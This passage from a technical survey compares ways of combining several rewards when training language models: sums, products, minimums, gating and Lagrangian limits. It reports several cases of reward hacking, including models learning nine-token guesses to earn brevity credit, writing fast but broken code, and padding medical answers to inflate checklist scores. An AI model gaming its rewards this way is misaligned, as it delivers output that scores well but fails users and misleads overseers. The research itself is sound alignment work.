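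Their remedy recalculates the weights during training. Each weight is the product of three factors, rescaled so that the weights average 1. The first factor grows as a reward's average falls below the average of all the rewards. The second grows with how much the reward varies relative to its own average, and the third grows when the reward stalls or declines. At the levels reached in step 40, the first factor alone would make accuracy count about 13 times as much as either of the other rewards. In a product of the three averages, accuracy's effective weight would be about 10 times that of either other reward, so both methods shift weight toward a lagging reward in a similar way.

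The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% |
| Equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| More weight on lower-scoring rewards | 43.5% | 97.0% | 96.9% |
| Adaptive weights with all three factors | **60.7%** | 70.2% | 69.3% |

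Only training with the adaptive weights made the model more accurate. But a product of these averages, with equal exponents, would rank that model below the other two trained models. Moving from the adaptive weights to equal weights cuts accuracy by 38 percent but raises each of the other scores by about 35 percent, so their product is higher. Doubling accuracy's exponent would narrowly put the adaptive weights first.

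The training algorithm also affected accuracy. With the same equal weights, accuracy was 54.3 percent after training with proximal policy optimization and 37.5 percent after training with GRPO.

In a second task, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, to answer questions correctly and cite its sources. On one benchmark, equal weights raised the citation score from 39 to 72 percent but lowered correctness from 22 to 15 percent. The adaptive weights reached 77 percent on citations and 65 percent on correctness. Since they did better on both, the loss in correctness was not needed to improve citations. The adaptive weights also produced a higher sum than training on the sum itself did.

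### Comparisons that favour multiplication

In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The model first decides whether a question needs step-by-step reasoning, reasons if so, and then answers. One reward is 1 if the decision was right, and another is 1 if the answer was right. A third reward is the share of three checks that the reasoning passes: logic, factual support and agreement with the answer. The main training score is 0.9 times the product of these three rewards plus 0.1 times a reward for format.

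In a separate run, they replaced the product with an ordinary average, so that a right answer reached by bad reasoning still earned something.

| Benchmark | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 46.1 | **49.4** |
| LogicVista | 60.7 | **63.8** |
| MMMU | 63.8 | **66.1** |

Multiplying improved final answers modestly but consistently. The comparison doesn't include how often the reasoning was sound under each rule, so it doesn't show whether multiplying protected each of the three values.

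In *Trust Your Memory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage for the product in a smart-home assistant that has to remember its users' habits. A language model judges each command on three points: whether it names the right device and settings, whether it keeps the structure of the request, and whether it avoids storing or using memories it shouldn't. Each judgment is 0 or 1, and the main reward is their product. A model with 4 billion parameters handled 62.0 percent of 389 test cases correctly when trained on the product and 57.3 percent when trained on the sum, a difference of 18 cases.

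Nearly all of the advantage came from requests that required the assistant to use a stored memory. The assistant trained with the product got 129 of 220 right, and the one trained with the sum got 110. On requests to change the memory, the sum did slightly better, with 86 of 116 right versus 84. Switching to the sum also makes a separate reward, for correctly identifying the type of request, count for less, because the sum can reach 3 and the product only 1. That probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because removing this separate reward while keeping the product lowered the score by only about one point.

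*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, gives the clearest comparison because it kept the wording of every requirement fixed. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics, which are checklists that another model uses to grade a response. Usually the grader checks each item separately and adds up the points. The researchers instead sorted the items into a few groups and gave points for a group only if the response satisfied every item in it. This method multiplies the 0/1 scores within each group, then takes a weighted sum across groups.

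The models received two scores, one for coverage and one for appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the same kind of detailed checklist used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether the response states an urgent referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | **54.1** | 26.6 |
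| Sum of separate items | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions that void them | 36.8 | **35.0** |
| The same rewritten items in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum made the model's answers four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. When the researchers halved the response limit and kept the sum, answers became 42 percent shorter but appropriateness stayed at about 27, so length wasn't the underlying cause of the low score.

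The problem was visible in the reward before any training. In 300 of the untrained model's answers, mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. When the items were grouped, mentioning an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward. But deleting the most important advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, less than the one-point change from harmless rewording.

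Grouping recovered about a third of the appropriateness that the sum had lost. It's harder to credit multiplication itself, because a single overall grade and a version that gave partial credit within each group both did as well as any of the groupings. The researchers therefore argue only that giving separate points for separate items causes much of the harm, not that all-or-nothing scoring is the better rule. On science questions, regrouping the original items and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

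### When every response scores zero

Multiplying removes some of the training signal, because a group of responses with tied scores provides no signal in GRPO. Suppose a response meets each of three requirements with probability 0.3, independently. It meets all three less than 3 percent of the time, so in a group of eight responses, all the products are zero about 80 percent of the time. With sums, all eight would tie in only about one group in 600.

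This happened in the medical study when all the items formed a single group. In about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response then got the same reward, as we would expect if a response earned the reward about 5 percent of the time. Appropriateness didn't fall, but coverage was lower than when the items were split into several groups.

The groups that remain can be misleading. If one response in eight scores 1 and the others score 0, GRPO's normalization gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. A lucky guess is reinforced as strongly as a careful solution, so if most successes are guesses, training will produce more guesses.

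Both successful uses of products described above reduce this difficulty. Shu and colleagues first trained their model on 400,000 worked examples and removed problems it couldn't solve, so it could often satisfy all the requirements from the start. Guo and colleagues' reward for identifying the type of request doesn't depend on the product, so it can still differ between responses whose products are all zero.

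### A product that still collapsed

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a product under harder conditions. They rewarded correctness together with something much easier, such as answering in fewer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Each reward was 0 or 1.

They first proved why adding the two goes wrong. In their model, an agent chooses among three actions, one that earns nothing and two that we can call guessing and solving. With one choice of parameters, a guess is always brief but is right only 10 percent of the time. Solving gives a right answer 91 percent of the time, and an answer that is both right and brief 10 percent of the time.

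| Action | Correct | Brief | Average sum | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.10 | 1.00 | **1.10** | 0.10 |
| Solve | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.10 |

Guessing has the higher sum because it always earns the brevity reward, while solving doesn't always earn the correctness reward. The theorem covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the score when a reward rises, and scores one success above none. Under any such rule, if solving sometimes fails and the two rewards don't always come together, GRPO's average update leads the agent to guess every time, even if it starts out mostly solving. The proof uses the fact that raising a response's own reward never lowers its normalized score, so guessing's reward advantage carries over to training.

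The theorem doesn't apply to a product, because a product gives one success alone the same score as none. But the last column shows that a product doesn't score solving above guessing either. Both actions earn both rewards 10 percent of the time, so an average of products ties them, although solving is right nine times as often. By an argument that Li and colleagues use for ties, training would then settle on whichever action was more common at the start. A product of averages would do better here, since it is highest when the agent guesses about half the time, which makes it right half the time and brief slightly more often. None of these training studies tested that version, because they all multiplied the rewards within each response.

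Giving correctness a larger weight in the sum helps in the table, but GRPO's normalization can undo this. If no response in a group is correct and half are brief, the brief ones get +1 and the others −1, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.1. On hard problems, most groups contain no correct response. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, two Qwen3 models of different sizes still learned to guess.

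Li and colleagues also trained both models on the minimum of the two rewards. When each reward is either 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, which is 1 if both rewards are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the table, pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct, and "both" is the share of single responses that are correct and brief. The last row shows results with the remedy described below.

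| Reward | Pass@4, 1.7B model | Both, 1.7B model | Pass@4, 4B model | Both, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| Correctness alone | **0.481** | 0.043 | **0.634** | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 0.207 |
| Minimum (same as product) | 0.142 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Brevity credited only if correct | 0.453 | **0.164** | 0.581 | **0.332** |

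The minimum did no better than the sum. Under either rule, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess.

The "both" columns give each model's average product, which training on the minimum was meant to maximize, and they show two separate failures. The first is a fault in the objective, which rates guessing above careful long solutions because a correct answer of 300 tokens scores zero. The 4B model trained on the minimum scored 0.205, while the one trained on correctness alone scored 0.118. The second failure is that training on the minimum did not find a better model with the same architecture and starting point. That model writes short, correct solutions and scores 0.332, and it earns a far higher reward under the minimum.

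The untrained models probably made the search difficult. On test problems, the smaller one was both correct and brief only 0.6 percent of the time. If the training problems were similar, at least 95 percent of its groups of eight answers would have received only zeros. A model in that position can quickly raise its reward by dropping its reasoning and guessing, while learning to reason in under 200 tokens takes much longer.

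Results for Llama models fit this explanation. Before training, they solved about half of their problems, which came from an easier set. When Li and colleagues used the minimum to reward correctness and brevity together, both Llama models ended with an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62, compared with 0.77 for training on correctness alone. They learned to reason briefly instead of guessing. The sum led the smaller Llama model to guess, so the minimum had an advantage there.

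A product loses even that advantage if a developer computes it by adding the logarithms of 0/1 rewards, with the usual small constant added to each reward. Each term then has only two possible values, so the total rises by the same amount with each success, as a sum does, and GRPO's normalization makes the two identical. Li and colleagues point out that the same is true of the log-sigmoid when the rewards are 0 and 1.

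### Crediting brevity only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' remedy, trust-anchored gating, treats one reward as the anchor and gives credit for the others only when a response earns the anchor. With correctness P as the anchor and brevity A as the other reward, the score is

P × (1 + λA)/(1 + λ),

where λ is a positive number that sets how much brevity matters. They used λ = 1, so a correct and brief answer scores 1, a correct but long one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0.

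This is still a product, but with a different zero point for brevity. Apart from a constant factor, it multiplies P by A + 1/λ, so with λ = 1 brevity counts as 2 when present and 1 when absent. A long answer therefore loses only half its score, while a wrong answer still scores zero, however short it is. In the example with guessing and solving, guessing now scores 0.10 and solving 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ, GRPO's average update then leads to solving, as long as solving sometimes works and the two rewards don't always occur together.

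The change also restores much of the lost signal, since the responses in a group with one correct long answer no longer all score zero. Pass@4 ended 3 to 5 points lower than with training on correctness alone, and responses were 33 percent shorter on the smaller model and 44 percent shorter on the larger one. Some guessing remains, since 39 percent of the smaller model's responses were short and wrong. Varying λ from 0.25 to 4 made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 0.254 and 0.282.

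Results on programming were similar. The researchers rewarded programs for passing all their tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. When trained with the sum, the smaller model wrote fast programs that didn't work, and pass@4 fell from 0.176 before training to 0.096. With gating, pass@4 rose to 0.355, slightly above the 0.325 from training on correctness alone, and the programs ran about 14 percent faster.

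To choose which reward is the anchor, Li and colleagues propose training a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measuring how unlikely the copy's responses would have been under the original model. The reward that changes the model least becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward that teaches shortcuts, such as nine-token guesses, would change the model more because the original model almost never took them. Correctness became the anchor in every experiment. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people really want, and a designer who already knows that correctness comes first doesn't need the test.

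Gating protects only the anchor, which here is correctness. If brevity and correctness conflict, a model can drop brevity entirely and still get half the maximum score on every problem. That is sensible for brevity, but it wouldn't suit two values that must both be preserved. Li and colleagues leave the case of several equally important rewards to later work.

### Bargaining over training steps

Nash's idea can also be applied to each change in the model. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested nine existing ways to combine objectives, including Nash-MTL (Navon et al., 2022). Nash-MTL estimates how much a small change to the model's parameters would improve each objective. Among changes of a given size, it picks the one with the highest product of improvements.

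Nash-MTL measures each improvement from the model's current state, whereas multiplying rewards measures each value from a fixed zero, so a value counts for more as its level falls. Under Nash-MTL, a value at 5 percent of its maximum gets no more help than one at 95 percent if both would improve at the same rate, and after a value has fallen, its lower level becomes the new zero. The method also relies on gradients estimated from samples, so a step that should improve every value may not.

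Lu and Jiang trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On two Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak under Nash-MTL and every other existing method but one, which hadn't learned much in the first place. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL improved all three objectives, and only the weighted sum made one objective worse while improving others. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

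Most of the loss in accuracy came from training on several objectives together. One of the Qwen2.5 models scored 0.535 when trained for accuracy alone and 0.359 when trained on a weighted sum of all three objectives.

They explain such losses with a formula they call the local covariance law. Let s be the combined score of a response and r its reward on one value. After a small training step of size η that keeps the model close to its previous behaviour, the average of r changes by about

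η × Cov(r, s),

where the covariance is taken over the model's own responses to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on that value.

The law accounts for the kind of collapse that Yuan and colleagues saw. Suppose 30 percent of responses are correct but break the format and length rules, 60 percent are wrong but follow both rules, and 10 percent are correct and follow both. The correct responses have an average sum of 1.5, and the wrong ones have a sum of 2. The covariance between accuracy and the sum is negative, so the next training step lowers accuracy. With a product, the correct responses average 0.25 and the wrong ones 0, so the next step raises accuracy.

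A product of 0/1 rewards can never have a negative covariance with any of them. A response that fails on one value has a product of zero, so the responses that succeed on that value can't have a lower average product. According to the law, a small enough step on the product therefore never lowers any value.

But one of Li and colleagues' runs seems to contradict this. As an extreme test, they rewarded correct answers and also rewarded negative ones, with the second reward imitating a faulty grader. Few of the problems have a negative answer. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the minimum of the two rewards cut its accuracy from 0.499 to 0.067, and 95 percent of its final answers were negative numbers.

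The law describes a step that adjusts the responses to each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. When the right answer is positive, no response can earn both rewards, so every product is zero and training does nothing to preserve accuracy on that problem. The few problems with negative answers do provide a signal, and the habit the model learns from them probably spreads to all the others. Li and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing else kept its accuracy from falling.

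Lu and Jiang's remedy keeps the weighted sum but raises a value's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on one of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The remedy didn't help with news summaries, where training cut the share of important content from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank to about four tokens. Covariances in that task were almost never negative, so the law did little to predict the drop. The law predicts the effect of one small step, and many steps together can still produce a bad result.

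## What can be lost even when the product is maximized?

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest product, so every number in the product is above zero. Something the designer cares about can still be lost, because the product may not include a number for it, or the number may be high when the thing it is meant to measure is not.

### Values missing from the list

Suppose three equally important values, A, B and C, share one unit of effort, but the designer lists only A and B. The product rule then gives A and B half the effort each and C none. If the true worth of the result is the product of all three, that worth is zero, the same as if all the effort had gone into A.

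Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that attributes omitted from a score fall to their minimum when the score is maximized, provided it is continuous and rises whenever a listed attribute rises. A product meets these conditions wherever the listed values are all positive, so the loss isn't specific to multiplication. The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for limited resources, that each has a lowest possible level, and that the optimizer settles on a final state. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state, lowering it slightly would free resources for a listed one and raise the score, so the optimizer would not have finished.

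Their example is a system that recommends content. It affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four levels can add up to at most 100. True worth is the sum of the four levels, but the designers list only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the system maximizes the product of the two listed levels.

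| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Product of listed two | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | **20** |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **50** | 14.1 |

The system makes things better at first and then worse, but someone who watched only the product would see it rise throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the final loss can be as large as we like. Roughly, every extreme change must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If that attribute's minimum is tolerable, gains elsewhere may outweigh its loss.

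The loss from leaving out a value is worst when the true worth is itself a product. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on humanity's long-term prospects, suggests that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. A designer who forgot the third factor would calculate a product of 0.71.

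Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider agents that partly share the designer's true objective. The agent gives weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the true objective. We can apply this to the three values by having the agent maximize λ times the logarithm of the geometric mean of A and B, plus 1 − λ times the logarithm of the geometric mean of all three. C then gets (1 − λ)/3 of the effort, which is 17 percent when λ is 0.5 and 3 percent when λ is 0.9. C also does better if work on A or B improves it, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

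Wang and Huang expect coverage to shrink as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools that interact adds something to evaluate. If every pair interacts, there are 55 things to check with 10 tools and 5,050 with 100. Five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. This count gives trivial and vital details equal weight, so the fall in coverage may overstate the danger. They also argue that a single overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. That seems too strong, since a product is a single score and maximizing it still protects every value on the list.

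*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues, more pessimistically, that if an agent is capable enough, almost any fixed objective that judges outcomes leads to catastrophe, because a safe one would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper puts the minimum at D/p bits, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

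The limit need not be prohibitive. Outcomes in Marklund and colleagues' model score at most 1. If pursuing an arbitrary objective would score about 0.001, and any score below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the limit is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get far larger amounts by supposing that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes. They also assume that the worth of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the worth of another. That assumption is usually false, which is why a list of values is useful. For example, someone who knows that honesty matters can judge many situations that nobody has described.

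Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to make the system keep every omitted attribute at its current level. This would prevent the loss in the example, but also any gain, because revenue and engagement can rise only if diversity or well-being falls. The second is to keep changing the list of attributes. If the designers first list only revenue and well-being and hold the rest fixed, the product rule moves both to 5. If they then do the same with engagement and diversity, all four reach 5, the best attainable state. But the designers have to know about all four attributes to choose these pairs.

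Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated updates to a reward model used to train small language models. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The language models tended to exploit the reward model's errors less over the rounds, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best, but some exploitation remained after the fourth. These runs corrected errors in a single measure, whereas adding a forgotten value to a product also requires somebody to notice that it is missing.

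### High scores for bad results

Even if the product includes every value, maximizing it protects only the measured scores. If invented citations double an answer's accuracy score, the product doubles just as it would if the answer were twice as accurate.

Multiplying helps when every score has an upper limit and a trick that works on one measure fails on another. Suppose three graders each give 0 or 1, and a certain kind of bad answer fools each of them with probability 0.1. If their mistakes are independent, such an answer has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a product of 1, but a 27 percent chance of getting a sum of at least 1. If all three make the same mistakes, the chance of getting a product of 1 rises to 10 percent. Searching through more answers also weakens the protection. Among 1,000 such answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one fools all three graders, even if their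 mistakes are independent.

If scores have no upper limit, a trick that inflates one score enough can offset any real loss in another, unless that other score falls to zero.

*FACES* (2026) compared ways of combining five scores for replies in emotional-support conversations. Among the quarter of replies that a weighted sum ranked highest, 2.4 percent were in the bottom quarter for either their support strategy or their final response, compared with none for the geometric mean. But the same scores were used to choose the replies and count the failures, so the comparison can't show whether the scores were right. *Grounding the Score* (2026) used a geometric mean over the steps of a model's reasoning about images, because one false premise can invalidate everything that follows. When used to pick the best of eight solutions, it did best or nearly best on the tests of final answers, although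 other scoring rules generally gave similar results.

Reward models often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced exploitation but didn't end it, because all the models had similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the combined judgments of several evaluators. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell, while the combined reward kept rising.

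Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more judges has limited value. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 judges are worth slightly fewer than two. Comparing the judges' scores can't expose a shared error, because it looks the same as a real difference in quality. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as questions with known answers.

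Their analysis concerns averages, but it also applies to a geometric mean if each judge's score is the true quality multiplied by an error. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, so independent errors partly cancel but shared errors remain. If every judge doubles the score of a confident answer, the geometric mean doubles too.

Rare but very large errors in a measure are especially dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, pursuing the measure does little harm. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme successes, higher scores tend to mean worse results among the top scores. In a product, one such error multiplies the whole score, which is another reason to cap each measure before multiplying.

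### One noisy score near zero

Underestimating a score affects the product most when the score is low. Suppose one answer deserves 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, and another deserves 0.5 and 0.1. The first has the higher product, 0.09 against 0.05. If the grader misjudges their clarity as 0.02 and 0.05, the products become 0.018 and 0.025, and the worse answer gets the higher product. An equally weighted sum still ranks the first answer higher, by 0.92 to 0.55.

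In a sum, a measure that barely separates good answers from bad ones may do little harm because its scores hardly vary. It can do more harm in a product, which is scale-invariant: halving a score halves the product, whether the score started at 0.9 or 0.02. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when every criterion on a checklist gets the same spread between good and bad answers. The share of groups that the average score ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because stretching the weak criteria also stretched their noise. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers gave better rankings, and a product needs such a limit even more than an average does.

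Rescaling a group's scores to run from 0 to 1, as FairDICE does with robot rewards, gives the lowest score a zero even when the scores barely differ. If two options score 0.700 and 0.701 for diversity, they become 0 and 1. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a system to rank lists of items, rescales scores this way before taking their geometric mean. It adds a small floor so that one low score can't make the whole reward zero, and notes that the method doesn't guarantee improvement on every objective.

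When zeros are replaced with a small positive number, the size of that number matters a great deal. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI, rescales three measures and replaces zeros with one billionth. An organization that comes first on two measures and last on the third then has a geometric mean of 0.001, while one that scores only 0.01 on all three gets 0.01, ten times as much.

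### Values that can't rise above zero

Sometimes C is correctly scored at zero under every available option. Every product is then zero, so the rule ranks a good result for A and B no higher than a terrible one.

Suppose a doctor ranks treatments by multiplying the patient's chance of recovery by their comfort, scored from 0 to 1. If recovery is impossible, every treatment scores zero, so the ranking gives no reason to relieve pain. If one treatment offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of recovery and the others offer none, that treatment ranks first however painful it is, as long as comfort stays above zero.

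The same value can dominate the decision when it is near zero, without creating any ties. Suppose an aggressive treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.1 percent to 1 percent and lowers comfort from 0.5 to 0.06. The product rises from 0.0005 to 0.0006, so maximizing it means choosing the treatment, which cuts comfort by 88 percent for less than one extra recovery per hundred patients. Some patients would agree to this, but the rule gives the same result for all of them.

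If a value is stuck at zero, a designer can drop it and multiply the rest. This works if the value really is unattainable. But if there is a tiny chance of raising it, the designer has to decide whether that chance is small enough to ignore, and the product doesn't determine this. If either of two values can be positive but not both, dropping one also sacrifices it, which is what the designer wanted to avoid.

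### Small chances of zero

When outcomes are uncertain, the rule may instead give too little weight to a possible loss. Suppose A and B are both 1, and a gamble would double A for certain but has a 49 percent chance of reducing B to 0. The averages would be 2 and 0.51. Their product is 1.02, which is higher than the current product of 1, so an agent that maximizes the product of averages would accept the gamble. B's average stays well above zero even though B is destroyed in almost half the cases.

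Taking a geometric mean over the possible outcomes, with their probabilities as exponents, rules out the gamble. But like taking the average logarithm, it also rules out accepting a one-in-a-million chance of losing B, however large the gain in A.

This extreme caution applies only when a value is exactly zero. Suppose A is always 1, and B is 1 except in one case in a million. The table shows how the geometric mean depends on B's level in that case.

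| B in the rare case | Geometric mean over outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999993 |
| One billionth | 0.99998 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.9998 |
| 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

If B shrinks to a billionth of its original value, the score drops by only 0.002 percent, but if B falls to zero, the score does too.

Defenders of the geometric mean can reply that an outcome should be scored zero wherever such caution is wanted, as in the earlier argument about a robot that must avoid some state no matter what. That works if at least one policy is certain to avoid the state. But a careful agent will rarely be certain of anything, and if every policy carries some risk, all the policies tie at zero. The agent could choose the policy with the lowest chance of zero and use the geometric mean only to break ties. But it would then give up nearly all of every value to reduce a risk from 2 in a million to 1.9 in a million.

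It can also be unclear which outcomes count as zero. An agent that maximizes the geometric mean might be offered a gamble with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth, as good as ours, and a 49 percent chance of destroying the one we have. If Earth is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the gamble ends in 2 or 0. Its geometric mean is 0, so the agent rejects it. But if there are also 100 equally good planets that the gamble can't affect, the total is 101 today and would become 102 or 100. The geometric mean is then about 101.015, which is more than 101, so the agent accepts, although the danger to Earth is the same.

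## When would a minimum, a hard limit or another rule protect a value better?

Two common alternatives to the product are maximizing the lowest value and setting a floor that no value may fall below. Suppose two values count equally and an agent must pick one of four options. Under the floor rule, each value must be at least 2, and the agent picks the option with the highest sum among those that meet this requirement.

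| Option | Sum | Product | Minimum | Sum with a floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | **10** | 9 | 1 | ruled out |
| B (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | **4** | 8 |
| C (3.5, 6) | 9.5 | **21** | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| D (7.7, 2) | 9.7 | 15.4 | 2 | **9.7** |

Without option D, the product and the floor would both lead to C. With D available, each of the four rules leads to a different option. D only just meets the floor, but the floor doesn't require the second value to be any higher, so the choice then depends on the sum.

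The rules also depend on different information about how the values are measured. If we measure the second value in a unit a third as large, its numbers triple and its floor becomes 6. The sum and the floor followed by the sum then pick C, and the minimum picks D. Only the product's choice stays the same. If we instead move the second value's zero point down by 10, its numbers rise by 10 and its floor becomes 12. The product and the minimum then switch to A, while the other two rules keep their choices.

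| Rule | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Sum | Scales, or weights that make up for them |
| Product | Zero points and exponents |
| Minimum | Scales and zero points |
| Floors, then a sum | Floors, and scales for the sum |
| Floors, then one main value | Floors |

### Protecting the lowest value

The minimum gives the strongest protection to whichever value is lowest. *On the fragility of values*, a forum post, uses it in a toy model of human values, where the utility function is the lowest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. An AI that maximizes this function can't neglect any of them. One commenter replied that this solution might be worse than the problem. An AI might have thousands of ways to multiply 999 components by a thousand, but be unable to use any of them because each would lower one last component by 0.001 percent.

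The objection is correct if the last component is already the lowest. If some other component were clearly lower, these plans would raise the minimum and the AI would adopt one. But maximizing a minimum means moving effort to whichever component is lowest. Many components can therefore end up tied for lowest, and the AI would then reject a plan that caused even a small loss to any of them.

The product has the opposite fault. Such a plan would increase it even if the last component fell to a billionth of its level, because the other 999 components would together multiply it by 10²⁹⁹⁷.

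The post also argues that a utility function can tolerate small errors once it includes every component. If a mistake adds between 0 and 1 to the score of each outcome, the AI picks an outcome whose true score is at most 1 below the best available. This bound holds for any score, but it protects individual values better when the score is a minimum. If the best attainable minimum is 50, every component stays at 49 or more. If the best attainable product of two values is 2,500, the bound guarantees only a product of at least 2,499, which could come from levels of 1 and 2,499.

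A plain minimum considers only the lowest value, so it ties (4, 4) with (4, 100). Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest values, then the third-lowest, and so on. Leximin also helps when a value can't rise above zero. If a patient has no chance of recovery under any treatment, leximin ranks the treatments by comfort, whereas a product gives them all zero. But leximin still ranks (4, 4) above (3.99, 1000000), and it would choose a painful treatment for a one-in-a-trillion chance of recovery.

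### Setting a limit

Floors are one kind of limit. During training, an algorithm can't just exclude the policies that break a limit, because they can't be identified in advance. The usual method gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, an extra weight that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy meets it.

Suppose the second value in the table must average at least 2, and its multiplier is m. Each option's score is the sum of its two values plus m times the second, leaving out a constant, so option A scores 10 + m and option C scores 9.5 + 6m. When m is below 0.1, A scores higher but falls short of the minimum, so m rises. When m is above 0.1, C scores higher and exceeds the minimum, so m falls. At 0.1 the two tie, and a policy that picks A 80 percent of the time and C otherwise averages 7.9 on the first value and 2 on the second.

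That policy meets the limit and has a higher sum than D. But 80 percent of the time, the second value is only 1. If a value must reach its floor every time, the limit has to apply to each outcome.

Developers have used limits on language-model rewards since at least 2023. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tackled the problem of weighting several reward models. Beyond a certain score, a reward model stops being a useful guide to quality, and they found that correlations between reward models affect where this happens. They used multipliers to keep each score within its useful range, which improved the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the same method for comparison and reported that the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy had met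 its limits. To address this, it replaced the smooth curve that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 with a simple cutoff.

Another method, Safe RLHF, maximizes a model's average helpfulness while keeping its average harm below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm, not just its average.

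Limits can also handle negative scores, which a product can't. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a policy to maximize safety while keeping its average helpfulness score at or above −0.6473. The starting policy scored −0.8867. Training cut the shortfall from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and on test data it was zero. The safety score also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60, so meeting the limit didn't require sacrificing safety in this experiment. The policy only had to choose between two candidate responses, and the scores came from learned reward models.

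### Limits against a product in training

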